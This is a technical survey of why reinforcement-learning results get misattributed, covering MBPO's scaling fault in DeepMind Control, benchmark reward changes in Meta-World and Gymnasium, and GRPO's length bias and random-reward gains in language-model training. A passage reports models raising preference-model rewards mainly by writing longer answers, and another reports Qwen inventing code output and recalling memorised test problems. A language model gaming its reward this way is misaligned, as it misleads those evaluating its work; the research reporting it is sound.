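A developer with a stuck DDPG agent would probably try a larger reward, more exploration or better data. A larger reward can't help in the idealised deadlock, because multiplying a slope of zero by 100 still gives zero. The test with optimal data rules out more exploration and better data as fixes. A denser reward might well work, since it would give the critic's estimate a slope. If it did, the developer would conclude that the reward had been the problem, although a different actor update works with the original reward.

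On Hopper's medium data, refining the reward would be wasted effort. ATAC already scores 94.0 there with no reward information, which leaves little to gain, and collecting different data or adjusting the pessimism would be more likely to change the result. Refining the reward could be worthwhile on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. A training run with every reward set to zero would help distinguish the two cases.

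In Hungry Thirsty, a developer who inherited the reward that suited Double DQN would be more likely to blame the algorithm. They could spend weeks adjusting A2C or give up on it, although training A2C on the true score would have shown that it could learn the task.

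## Algorithms that failed when the benchmark changed, 2019–2026

An algorithm developed on one set of tasks can fail on a similar set, and a reward tuned for one algorithm can make another look bad. Researchers usually compare algorithms on a benchmark, a standard collection of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. An algorithm can do well on one benchmark and badly on another for reasons other than its central idea. When an algorithm called MBPO did badly on a second benchmark, much of the failure came from how its program scaled and represented the numbers it had to predict. In other cases, the benchmark's rewards had changed between versions, and researchers attributed the resulting differences to the algorithms.

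### How MBPO uses a learned model

Agents usually need a lot of experience, which is slow and expensive to collect on a real robot. MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization), published in 2019, reduces this need by learning to predict the environment and then training on the predictions. Richard Sutton proposed the general approach, called Dyna, in 1991. MBPO uses SAC to choose actions, which also solved the line task that DDPG got stuck on.

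Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, wrote a fast version of MBPO, which works as follows:

1. The agent takes a step in the environment and stores the transition in a replay buffer.
2. Every 250 steps, the program retrains seven neural networks on the buffer. Given a state and an action, each network predicts the next state and the reward. Together they form the model.
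3. After each real step, the program picks 400 stored states, chooses an action for each with the current policy, and uses the model to predict what would follow. This produces 400 synthetic transitions.
4. SAC then trains on batches in which 95% of the transitions are synthetic and 5% are real.

Without the synthetic transitions, MBPO is just SAC. Comparing the two with the same settings is therefore an ablation of the learned model.

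### Success in Gym, failure in DeepMind Control

MBPO matched or beat SAC in six robot tasks from OpenAI Gym, as the original work had reported. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then tried the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and uses the same physics simulator, MuJoCo. With unchanged settings, MBPO never improved on a random policy in seven of fifteen tasks (they counted six in an earlier paper), although SAC learned in those same tasks.

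MBPO had about 1,000 citations by late 2024, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two studies that had tested it in DeepMind Control. One reason may be the computing time required. They estimate that the original program would have needed 104 days on one graphics processor to run six tasks with six seeds each, while theirs needed about four days.

ALM, another Dyna-style algorithm, showed the same pattern, though it builds on DDPG instead of SAC. It learned nothing in six DeepMind Control tasks but performed well once the researchers removed its synthetic data. They concluded that the gap between the benchmarks was fundamental and that modern techniques couldn't close it. They didn't blame the Dyna idea itself, because DreamerV3, which also trains on a model's predictions, does very well in DeepMind Control.

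Before reaching that conclusion, they had tested four possible explanations:

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate model | Replace the model with the simulator itself | MBPO learned, but didn't consistently beat SAC in four of six tasks |
| Wildly wrong value estimates | Add layer normalisation to the value network | Estimates became less extreme, but MBPO still didn't consistently beat SAC |
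| Loss of plasticity, in which long training makes a network less able to learn | Reset the networks every 20,000 steps | Resetting the model changed nothing. Resetting SAC's networks helped in three tasks, but SAC with resets did better still |
| Poor settings | Try 174 combinations in 441 runs | None learned consistently |

The search over settings varied the model's size, its learning rate, how often it was retrained and how much synthetic data it produced. It couldn't have found the eventual fix because no run changed the scale of the numbers the model had to predict.

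MBPO severely underestimated values in several tasks. When the simulator replaced its learned model, giving it a perfect model, the underestimation was much less severe. The learned model was therefore making the value estimates worse, although its errors didn't seem to explain everything.

### Why the predicted rewards vanished

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, looked for the fault in MBPO's model. They first had to test the model separately from the agent, because an agent that never improves collects poor data, which makes the model poor too. They trained three SAC agents on humanoid-stand, a DeepMind Control task in which a simulated humanoid has to stand up, and kept the replay buffer of the most consistently successful one. They then gradually fed this data to the model, as if MBPO had collected it. They did the same with Gym's Walker2d,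 where MBPO works.

The humanoid data included many rewards well above 0, but the model's predictions clustered near 0. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced this to how MBPO trains the model. Each network predicts the next state and the reward together, and a single loss adds up the errors. In DeepMind Control, the reward is always between 0 and 1, while some of the numbers describing a robot's motion can be much larger.

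Suppose that a joint's velocity typically varies by 10 and the reward by 0.2. A model that misjudges the velocity by 1 has a squared error of 1. Ignoring what affects the reward and always predicting its average adds a squared error of only 0.04:

| Scale of the targets | Squared error from misjudging velocity by 1 | Squared error from always predicting the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.04 |
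| Each divided by its typical variation | 0.01 | 1 |

On the original scale, the network reduces its error far more by refining its velocity predictions than by learning to predict the reward. MBPO's actual loss divides each squared error by a variance that the network also predicts. This could in principle even out the scales, but it evidently didn't in humanoid-stand. A network's outputs usually start near 0, so an output that hardly learns may stay there.

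Synthetic transitions make up about 243 of the 256 in each training batch, so the false rewards far outnumber the real ones. If the true reward is 0.8 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the correct value is 80. If 95% of the transitions instead show a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.04 and the value estimate settles at 4. The agent then has little incentive to stand up, keeps behaving almost at random, and collects few high-reward examples for the model to learn from.

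This explains value estimates near zero better than it explains the most extreme ones, which reached about −100,000,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value that low would require an average reward of about −1,000,000 per step. Something else must have amplified the error, perhaps bootstrapping from states that the model predicted badly.

The fix is to normalise each target separately. Before each retraining, the program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the reward and of every number in the state, and uses them to put all the targets on the same scale. It converts the model's predictions back afterwards. MBPO already normalised the model's inputs but not its outputs. Pop-Art had applied the same principle to value estimates years earlier.

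With normalised targets, the error in the predicted rewards fell almost to zero, the value estimates rose, and MBPO did better than a random policy on humanoid-stand for the first time. The plots of values and returns average three seeds. The plot of predicted rewards shows only one, though Barkley and Fridovich-Keil saw the same underestimation in several. The improvement is good evidence that unequal scales were part of the problem, but MBPO still did worse than SAC.

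### Predicting changes instead of states

MBPO's model predicts the change in state, which the program adds to the current state to get the next one. If a robot's torso rises from 1.30 to 1.32 metres, the target is 0.02 metres. This is common practice because most quantities change little in a single step, so the model doesn't have to learn to reproduce the whole state.

The networks output a variance with each prediction to indicate how uncertain it is. Even with normalised targets, the predicted variance was much higher on humanoid-stand than on Walker2d. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil trained the model to predict the next state directly instead of the change in state, the variance on humanoid-stand dropped sharply. They argue that predicting changes had made the synthetic transitions too unreliable to learn from.

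Both variance plots show a single seed, and the comparison between the two kinds of target may be misleading. Suppose a joint's position varies by 1 over the whole buffer but by only 0.1 from one step to the next. An error of 0.05 is half the typical change but a twentieth of the typical variation in position, so on the normalised scale it gives a variance of 0.25 for a model that predicts changes and 0.0025 for one that predicts positions. If the plotted variances use that scale, some of the drop comes from the change of units.

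The agents' returns are better evidence. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried all four combinations of the two repairs on the seven failed tasks, with three seeds per combination:

| The model predicts | Normalised targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in state | no | close to random |
| Change in state | yes | modest improvement, but low returns |
| Next state | no | close to random |
| Next state | yes | strong, stable returns in five of seven tasks |

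The experiment shows that both changes are necessary in five tasks. Even with only three seeds, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the difference between random behaviour and successful learning is large and occurred in all five. Predicting the next state without normalisation may even have made the mismatch worse, because states are usually larger numbers than the changes between them. The experiment doesn't show that variance is the reason the second change helps.

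### How well the repaired algorithm works

In the main comparison, with six seeds per task, the repaired MBPO beat SAC in five of the seven tasks where the original had failed, three with the humanoid and two with a four-legged robot. It also matched the original in all six Gym tasks. Doubling the width of the model's layers helped further, although the paper's main text reports this for the four-legged robot and its appendix reports it only for the humanoid.

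Researchers had already tried to protect MBPO from bad synthetic data by discarding predictions that looked uncertain. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two such algorithms on humanoid-stand. M2AC keeps the half of the synthetic transitions on which the networks agree most and lowers their rewards according to the remaining disagreement. MACURA sets a threshold for disagreement and can reject every prediction. Both algorithms performed at the level of a random policy with the original model but learned with the repaired one.

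A likely reason is that the networks can agree and still be wrong. If all seven wrongly predict a reward near 0, a filter based on disagreement won't reject the prediction. M2AC also lowers rewards that are already too low. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil didn't tune either algorithm extensively for the new task, but the recovery with the repaired model makes poor tuning an unlikely explanation for the failure.

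The two tasks that remain unsolved both use Hopper. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspected its touch sensor, whose signal jumps when the foot hits the ground. The model predicts each value as a smooth bell curve, which fits such a jump badly. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop.

MBPO had also done worse than SAC on Hopper when the simulator replaced the learned model, so the sensor can't be the whole explanation. As a perfect model, the simulator predicts the touch signal correctly, has no badly scaled targets and adds no false uncertainty. Part of the Hopper failure must therefore come from how SAC uses synthetic data, even when the data is accurate.

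### A sound reward on an awkward scale

MBPO's failure on humanoid-stand points to a fault in the algorithm, because the reward was sound. Standing earns a far higher return than lying on the floor, and SAC learned to stand from the same reward. But the reward also contributed, because its small scale was one of the conditions that made MBPO fail.

If a developer had multiplied the reward by 100, MBPO might have started to learn. That would have looked like proof of a bad reward, even though the change wouldn't have affected which behaviour was best. It makes more sense to blame the algorithm for handling only some reward scales, since a benchmark's designers can't anticipate what every algorithm will need.

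The reason the problem didn't appear in Gym is less certain. Gym's rewards aren't confined to the range from 0 to 1, but the two benchmarks also differ in joint stiffness, damping, time step length and the rule for ending episodes. Shrinking Gym's rewards to see whether MBPO then fails would test the effect of scale directly, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil report no such experiment.

### Hopper tasks that rank algorithms differently

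Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, had already noticed the problem on Hopper. They argue that an algorithm that performs well on one benchmark should also perform well on others with similar objectives. Both benchmarks have a one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forward, but the tasks differ in three ways:

- The DeepMind Control robot has an extra joint in its torso.
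- Its reward stays between 0 and 1, while Gym adds a survival bonus to a reward for speed and subtracts a small penalty for effort.
- Gym ends the episode when the robot falls. DeepMind Control lets it lie on the ground, earning nothing, until 1,000 steps have passed.

Voelcker and colleagues trained SAC, MBPO and ALM with 30 seeds on both tasks, and also on Gym's Hopper with the ending rule switched off:

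| Algorithm | Gym | Gym, no ending after a fall | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | learns the task | similar returns | struggles |
| MBPO | as good as SAC or better | struggles | earns nothing |
| ALM | as good as SAC or better | similar returns | earns nothing |

A researcher who tested only on Gym would recommend MBPO or ALM over SAC, but one who tested only on DeepMind Control would recommend SAC. With thirty seeds, the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. TD-MPC2 also uses a learned model and does well on the DeepMind Control version, so the failure isn't general to learned models.

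The middle column helps show whether the ending rule explains the reversal. The rule may explain part of MBPO's reversal, because switching it off caused trouble even though the robot and the reward formula stayed the same. It can't fully explain ALM's, since ALM still learned in Gym without the rule. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil add that MBPO did fairly well on DeepMind Control's two-legged walker, where episodes don't end after a fall either. Nobody has yet changed the remaining differences between the two benchmarks one at a time.

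Voelcker and colleagues also tested DIAYN, an algorithm that learns without any reward from the task. It practises a set of "skills" and favours those that a second network can easily tell apart. In the original experiments on Gym's Hopper, the robot learned a variety of hops and other movements. In DeepMind Control, it went straight to a distinct pose for each skill and stayed there.

When a fallen robot can lie on the ground for the rest of the episode, DIAYN can easily make skills distinguishable by having the robot hold a different pose for each one. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that the movement in the original results depended on the rule that ends an episode after a fall, as well as on DIAYN. They compared the skills by eye and didn't run DIAYN on Gym's Hopper without that rule, so the extra joint could also have contributed to the difference.

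### Two sets of rewards in Meta-World

A benchmark's tasks can also change while keeping their names. Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or picking up an object. Researchers use it to test whether one agent can learn many tasks, scoring the agent by how often it succeeds. The best-known selections are MT10, with 10 tasks, and MT50, with all 50.

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, report that Meta-World's developers replaced the benchmark's original rewards, V1, with a new set, V2. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward reaches about 1,200 per step and the V2 reward reaches 10. Both versions define success the same way, so success rates from before and after the change look comparable even though the agents learned from different rewards.

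They don't compare well, as three methods for sharing one network between tasks illustrate. In a 2024 comparison, MOORE had the highest success rate, but it had trained on V2, while the figures for Soft Modularization came from V1. McLean and colleagues ran all three methods on both sets of rewards, with ten seeds:

| Tasks and rewards | MOORE | Soft Modularization | PaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10, as published in 2024 | 88.7% | 71.8% | 85.4% |
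| MT10, new runs on V1 | 61.4% | 71.4% | 26.2% |
| MT10, new runs on V2 | 83.2% | 84.9% | 73.6% |
| MT50, as published in 2024 | 72.9% | 61.0% | 57.3% |
| MT50, new runs on V1 | 61.2% | 60.6% | 18.6% |
| MT50, new runs on V2 | 65.3% | 65.8% | 58.4% |

On MT10, MOORE's published lead over Soft Modularization was 16.9 points. When both trained on the V2 rewards, Soft Modularization led by 1.7 points. The new rewards alone raised its score by 13.5 points, which explains most of the published gap. Most of the rest is due to MOORE scoring 5.5 points lower in the new runs than in its own paper.

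The result for MT50 is less certain. In the table above, the two methods score about the same on V2, but another table in the same paper lists MOORE at 72.0% instead of 65.3%, which would put it 6.2 points ahead. The two tables also list different published scores for PaCo on MT10. The MT10 comparison between Soft Modularization and MOORE is the most certain part of the new conclusion, because the figures for those methods are the same in both tables.

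Every multi-task method that McLean and colleagues tested did better on V2. They attribute this to reward scale, because V2's returns are more similar across tasks and the agents' value estimates had much less error. Hessel and colleagues' work on Atari makes this plausible. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1,200 at every step adds up to a return of 120,000, while a reward of 10 at every step adds up to 1,000.

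But V2 changed more than the scale of the rewards. The developers had written the V1 rewards by adapting a single formula, which led the arm through a fixed sequence of movements. For some tasks, no amount of training on that reward would have produced a high success rate. They wrote the V2 rewards task by task, adding terms until PPO could learn, and PPO reached about 90% success in at least 45 of the 50 tasks. V2 may therefore suit PPO better than it suits some other algorithms. The developers also found that a maximum reward of 10 worked significantly better than a maximum of 1. Dividing the V1 rewards by a constant and training again would show how much of the improvement comes from scale.

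The reward version also affected meta-learning, in which an agent practises on some tasks to adapt quickly to new ones. Two standard methods, MAML and RL², did about equally well on V2, but RL² did much worse than MAML on V1. RL² feeds past rewards into its network, and McLean and colleagues think the large, unnormalised V1 rewards made it hard to train. Someone who compared the methods only on V1 could have concluded that MAML was better at adapting.

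Some researchers knew about the change much earlier. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explains that its baseline scores differed from those in the original Meta-World paper because the developers had rewritten many of the rewards after users reported problems. The new version of the benchmark offers both sets of rewards, so researchers can state which they used. McLean and colleagues also recommend rerunning competing methods instead of copying their published scores.

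### Reward errors in Gymnasium's walking tasks

Gym's walking robots have also had errors in their rewards, some of which lasted for years. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, versions of these tasks before version 5 gave the survival bonus at every step, even when the robot was "unhealthy", which usually means that it had fallen. Version 5, dated 8 October 2024 in Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, gives the bonus only when the robot is healthy, and the developers report that agents learn faster as a result.

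For the two-legged Walker2d, Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* gives the bonus as 1 per step and explains that, by default, an episode ends as soon as the robot is unhealthy. The error therefore added only one point for a fall, while a good episode earns thousands. But the agent received that point at the step from which it has to learn that falling is bad. Versions 2 to 4 also gave the left foot a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, so the right foot slid more easily. Version 5 sets both to 1.9. An agent's score on version 5 therefore isn't directly comparable with one on version 4, even if the algorithm and its code are identical.

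Another error involved the penalty for forceful contact in the rewards for Humanoid and the four-legged Ant. In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, on GitHub, users reported in 2019 that these forces were always zero with version 2.0 of the MuJoCo simulator, so the penalty had no effect. Two researchers could therefore both report results for "Ant-v3" while training on different rewards because they had installed different versions of MuJoCo.

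The missing penalty also misled the developers. They had noticed worse results when the robot's observations included contact forces, and blamed the observations. In December 2022, in a discussion reposted on Lightrun, one of them conceded that this explanation was wrong because they had overlooked the effect of adding or removing the contact penalty. The developer promised to run experiments to separate the two changes. The concession is a good reason to drop the original explanation, but it doesn't establish how much the penalty mattered.

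Many programs run several copies of a task at once to collect experience faster, and Gymnasium's tool for rescaling rewards has a separate version for them. Until a release on 22 April 2026 corrected it, this version worked differently from the one for a single copy. Two programs could therefore use the same task, algorithm and reward normalisation but train their agents on differently scaled rewards.

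## Longer answers and random rewards in language-model training, 2025–2026

Since 2025, much of the debate over what causes training results has shifted to language models that learn mathematics by reinforcement learning. One result that drew particular attention was that models wrote longer and longer answers as training went on, which many people read as a sign of emerging reasoning. Another was that one family of models improved greatly when its rewards were random. The training algorithm is a suspected cause in both cases, and the second is still in dispute.

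### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

In verifiable-reward training, a program scores the model's answers. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, and it runs unit tests on code. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. According to Gupta and Joshi, the name comes from a training recipe called Tülu 3, and the approach became popular with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

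DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It resembles PPO but needs no value function, because it compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes G answers to a question, and the checker gives each one a reward rᵢ.
2. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std.
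3. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model to maximise

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ).

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρᵢₜ is PPO's probability ratio for its token t. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantage is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

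### Longer answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked solutions. Its answers grew steadily longer during training and increasingly included passages re-examining earlier steps, a behavior that became known as the "aha moment". Many people took the growing length as evidence that the model was learning to reason.

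Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed to a less interesting cause, the factor 1/|yᵢ| in GRPO's formula. Because of it, each token in a long answer counts for less than each token in a short one:

| Answer | Advantage | Length | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | −1 | 100 tokens | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | −1 | 1,000 tokens | −0.001 |
| Correct, short | +1 | 100 tokens | +0.01 |
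| Correct, long | +1 | 1,000 tokens | +0.001 |

The two wrong answers are equally bad, but the penalty per token is ten times smaller for the long one. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more than long ones, while favouring short answers among correct ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a second bias. The standard deviation is 0.33 if one of eight answers is correct and 0.5 if four are, so the same difference in reward counts about 1.5 times as much on the harder question. Very easy questions get the same extra weight.

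Liu and colleagues checked five open-source PPO programs for language models and found that all five divided by answer length, although the published PPO objective doesn't. Some other groups had reproduced the growth in length with PPO, which seemed to show that GRPO wasn't the cause, but their code contained the same bias. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text fills a context of fixed length and the division changes nothing.

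### What happened without the division

Liu and colleagues' corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics. With both algorithms, answers became longer as rewards rose. After rewards levelled off, answers kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining gave similar results.

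This is good evidence that GRPO's formula causes some of the growth, particularly late in training. Answers also lengthened under Dr. GRPO, so the formula doesn't cause all of it. The experiment removed both divisions together, so it can't show how much the division by length contributed on its own.

The cause is less certain for DeepSeek-R1-Zero itself, because nobody outside DeepSeek has retrained it without the division. Liu and colleagues compared its answers with those of the model it started from. The average correct answer had grown from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, although the bias should favour shorter correct answers. The model writes each answer before it is marked right or wrong, so training that lengthens wrong answers could also lengthen correct ones. It had also learned to solve harder problems, which need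 more working. Longer reasoning probably helped, and the formula added to the length.

The "aha moment" is weaker evidence of new reasoning than it first appeared. The starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each of a set of questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers sometimes included self-reflection. For nearly half of these questions, answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

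### A small effect in GRPO and a larger one in GSPO

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, agree that GRPO has this bias but consider its effect "not very significant". They argue that correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update, so the pull towards short correct answers roughly balances the pull towards long wrong ones. They don't test this by training GRPO with and without the division, so the Dr. GRPO experiment is stronger evidence on this point.

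They find a larger effect in GSPO, a later algorithm that replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

s = (π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1/|y|).

GSPO clips this ratio, so an answer that passes the limit drops out of the update. In these experiments, a correct answer dropped out when its ratio rose above 1.0025 and a wrong one when its ratio fell below 0.998. The limit for wrong answers is closer to 1, so more of them drop out. Correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones.

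Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same image-and-text model with GRPO and GSPO, changing only the loss function. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. To correct this, they multiplied each answer's loss by its length, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition exam, by up to 2.9 points over GSPO for one text model and 6.9 for another.

Answer length also depended on what the training questions required. With GSPO, the image-and-text model's answers shortened when it trained on a general set of science questions, but lengthened when the researchers added harder mathematics problems. A rise in answer length therefore doesn't show whether the formula or the questions caused it.

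A program may score an answer as wrong because it reached the length limit, even though the model might have been about to solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that this penalty acts as noise in the reward. Leaving unfinished answers out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

### When the reward favoured length

Longer answers had a different cause in earlier training on human preferences, where the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. They tried many ways of limiting length and concluded that the main source of the problem was the reward model, which had learned from its training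 data to score longer answers higher.

The reward was therefore at fault in that case, and a different policy-gradient formula would not have removed the incentive. An answer checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer of any length, so it does not directly favor longer answers. It can still encourage them indirectly if they are more often correct, but that is what the designer wants. Both kinds of training can produce the same rise in answer length, but they need different fixes.

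### Improvement from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five kinds of reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4% before training. After 300 steps, it had improved by:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
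| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 points |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The exact probability of rewarding an answer didn't seem to matter, since values of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 eventually gave similar improvements. With a probability of 0, every answer got the same reward and the model learned nothing.

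Models from other families, including Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, mostly gained little from the random and wrong-answer rewards, and some became worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that train with little or no outside information about correct answers. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore credit it with an improvement that random rewards would also have produced.

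### Why a random reward should teach nothing

Randomly rewarding some correct answers does not by itself reinforce correct answers overall, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Answers that receive no reward therefore have negative advantages, and if most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the unrewarded ones.

Without clipping, the average update is exactly zero. The advantage A doesn't depend on which answer the model wrote, so the average of the product separates into two averages:

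E[A × ∇ρ] = E[A] × E[∇ρ] = 0 × E[∇ρ] = 0.

When a coin toss decides the reward, training is as likely to lower any token's probability as to raise it, and by the same amount on average. Gupta and Joshi's general formula leads to the same conclusion. Random checker errors multiply the useful signal by 1 minus the share of wrong answers the checker accepts minus the share of correct answers it rejects. A coin toss makes both shares 0.5, which leaves no useful signal.

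Even when the updates average zero, they still move the model at random in a single run, and it may end up better or worse. A claim that random rewards improve a model therefore needs an average over many runs.

### Clipping as the source of a signal

Clipping can make the average update non-zero. With ε at 0.2, it blocks further increases once a token's probability ratio passes 1.2 but still allows decreases. Increases and decreases then no longer cancel, so the average update lowers the token's probability. Below 0.8, clipping blocks only further decreases, so the average update raises it.

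Shao and colleagues argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to write, because the limits depend on a token's old probability:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 never reaches its upper clipping limit, because that limit is above 1. Clipping can only raise its probability. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches its upper limit after a rise of only 0.004.

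Clipping can amplify a habit in this way, but the model improves only if the habit is useful. Shao and colleagues identified one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers and, unable to run the code, made up the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time. Other answers were correct much less often, at a rate the paper gives as 28.0% in one place and 35.0% in another. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

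They also changed the habit of writing code directly, by making the Qwen model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. These results are strong evidence that writing code helps the Qwen model and that other families lack a useful habit of this kind. They don't show that clipping made the habit more common.

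To test whether clipping caused the gains from random rewards, Shao and colleagues removed its effect in three ways. One version switched clipping off in the code, and the other two made only one update per batch of answers, so every ratio stayed at 1 and nothing was clipped. Random rewards raised the score by about 21 points with clipping, but none of the three versions gave a robust improvement in 650 steps. However, repeated runs without clipping varied widely, and some reached high scores by chance, which weakens the comparison.

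Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained a similar Qwen model on random rewards with different algorithms. RLOO and REBEL, which don't clip, left its performance flat. GRPO improved it with one random seed and made it worse with another, and PPO could also change it a great deal. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever had been more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, did not.

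The toy problem supports the idea that GRPO reinforces existing preferences, but the run that got worse suggests that this doesn't reliably help on mathematics. Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments in which Lv and colleagues trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards on some questions. With 40% reversed, the model still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. With 50% reversed, the rewards carried no information on average, and the model learned nothing.

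### Test questions seen in pretraining

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's pretraining data had included the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, neither model could complete any.

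This is hard to explain unless Qwen had seen many of the problems. To test whether that explains the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues created RandomCalculation, a set of randomly generated sums that couldn't have appeared in any training data, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on sums with five and ten steps. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, and the trained model did better than the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

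However, besides being new, the sums differ from MATH-500 problems in being pure arithmetic with long decimal answers, so choosing a better method may not help much. Wu and colleagues also trained on 700 of these sums instead of a large set of competition problems, and their correct reward gave partial credit for near misses. The failure of random rewards might come from any of these differences.

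Shao and colleagues' own results allow a fairer comparison because they include two exams of the same type. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 20% of the problems from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025. This fits the memory explanation, though each exam has only 30 problems.

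However, Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which would have made a memorised answer wrong. It stopped writing code when they retold the same problem as a different story. The model may have memorised types of problem and their methods as well as particular answers.

The memory and clipping explanations are largely compatible. Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely tokens and argue that memorised answers consist of such tokens. In their account, the random reward has an effect through clipping, and that effect is an improvement because the model has memorised answers. They disagree with Shao and colleagues about what the training brings out.

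### The reply from ICLR 2026

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They calculated the largest possible clipping correction under Shao and colleagues' settings. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times larger than the correction. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful signal.

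This calculation doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the large term is as often positive as negative, so it tends to cancel out. The typical total of n random steps of size 17 is 17√n, while n steps of size 1 in the same direction add up to n, which is larger once n exceeds 289. The clipping correction doesn't always point the same way either, so this example overstates its effect, but a small term can still matter if its direction is consistent.

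Their experiments are a more serious challenge. They trained the same model with the same main settings and found the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had reported:

| | Shao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards with clipping | about 21 points better | sometimes worse |
| Random rewards without clipping | no robust improvement | often better |

Both groups saw large differences between runs, so chance may explain part of the conflict. Chen and colleagues also used a different prompt, the default in another training program. This model is unusually sensitive to prompts, and Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its score.

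Chen and colleagues confirmed that clipping affects the model's behaviour. Its answers became less varied during training with clipping and more varied without it, though accuracy could rise in either case. They also showed mathematically that random rewards can change the variety of a model's answers even without clipping, because random updates that average to zero can still have a small average effect on behaviour, which the usual first-order calculation ignores.

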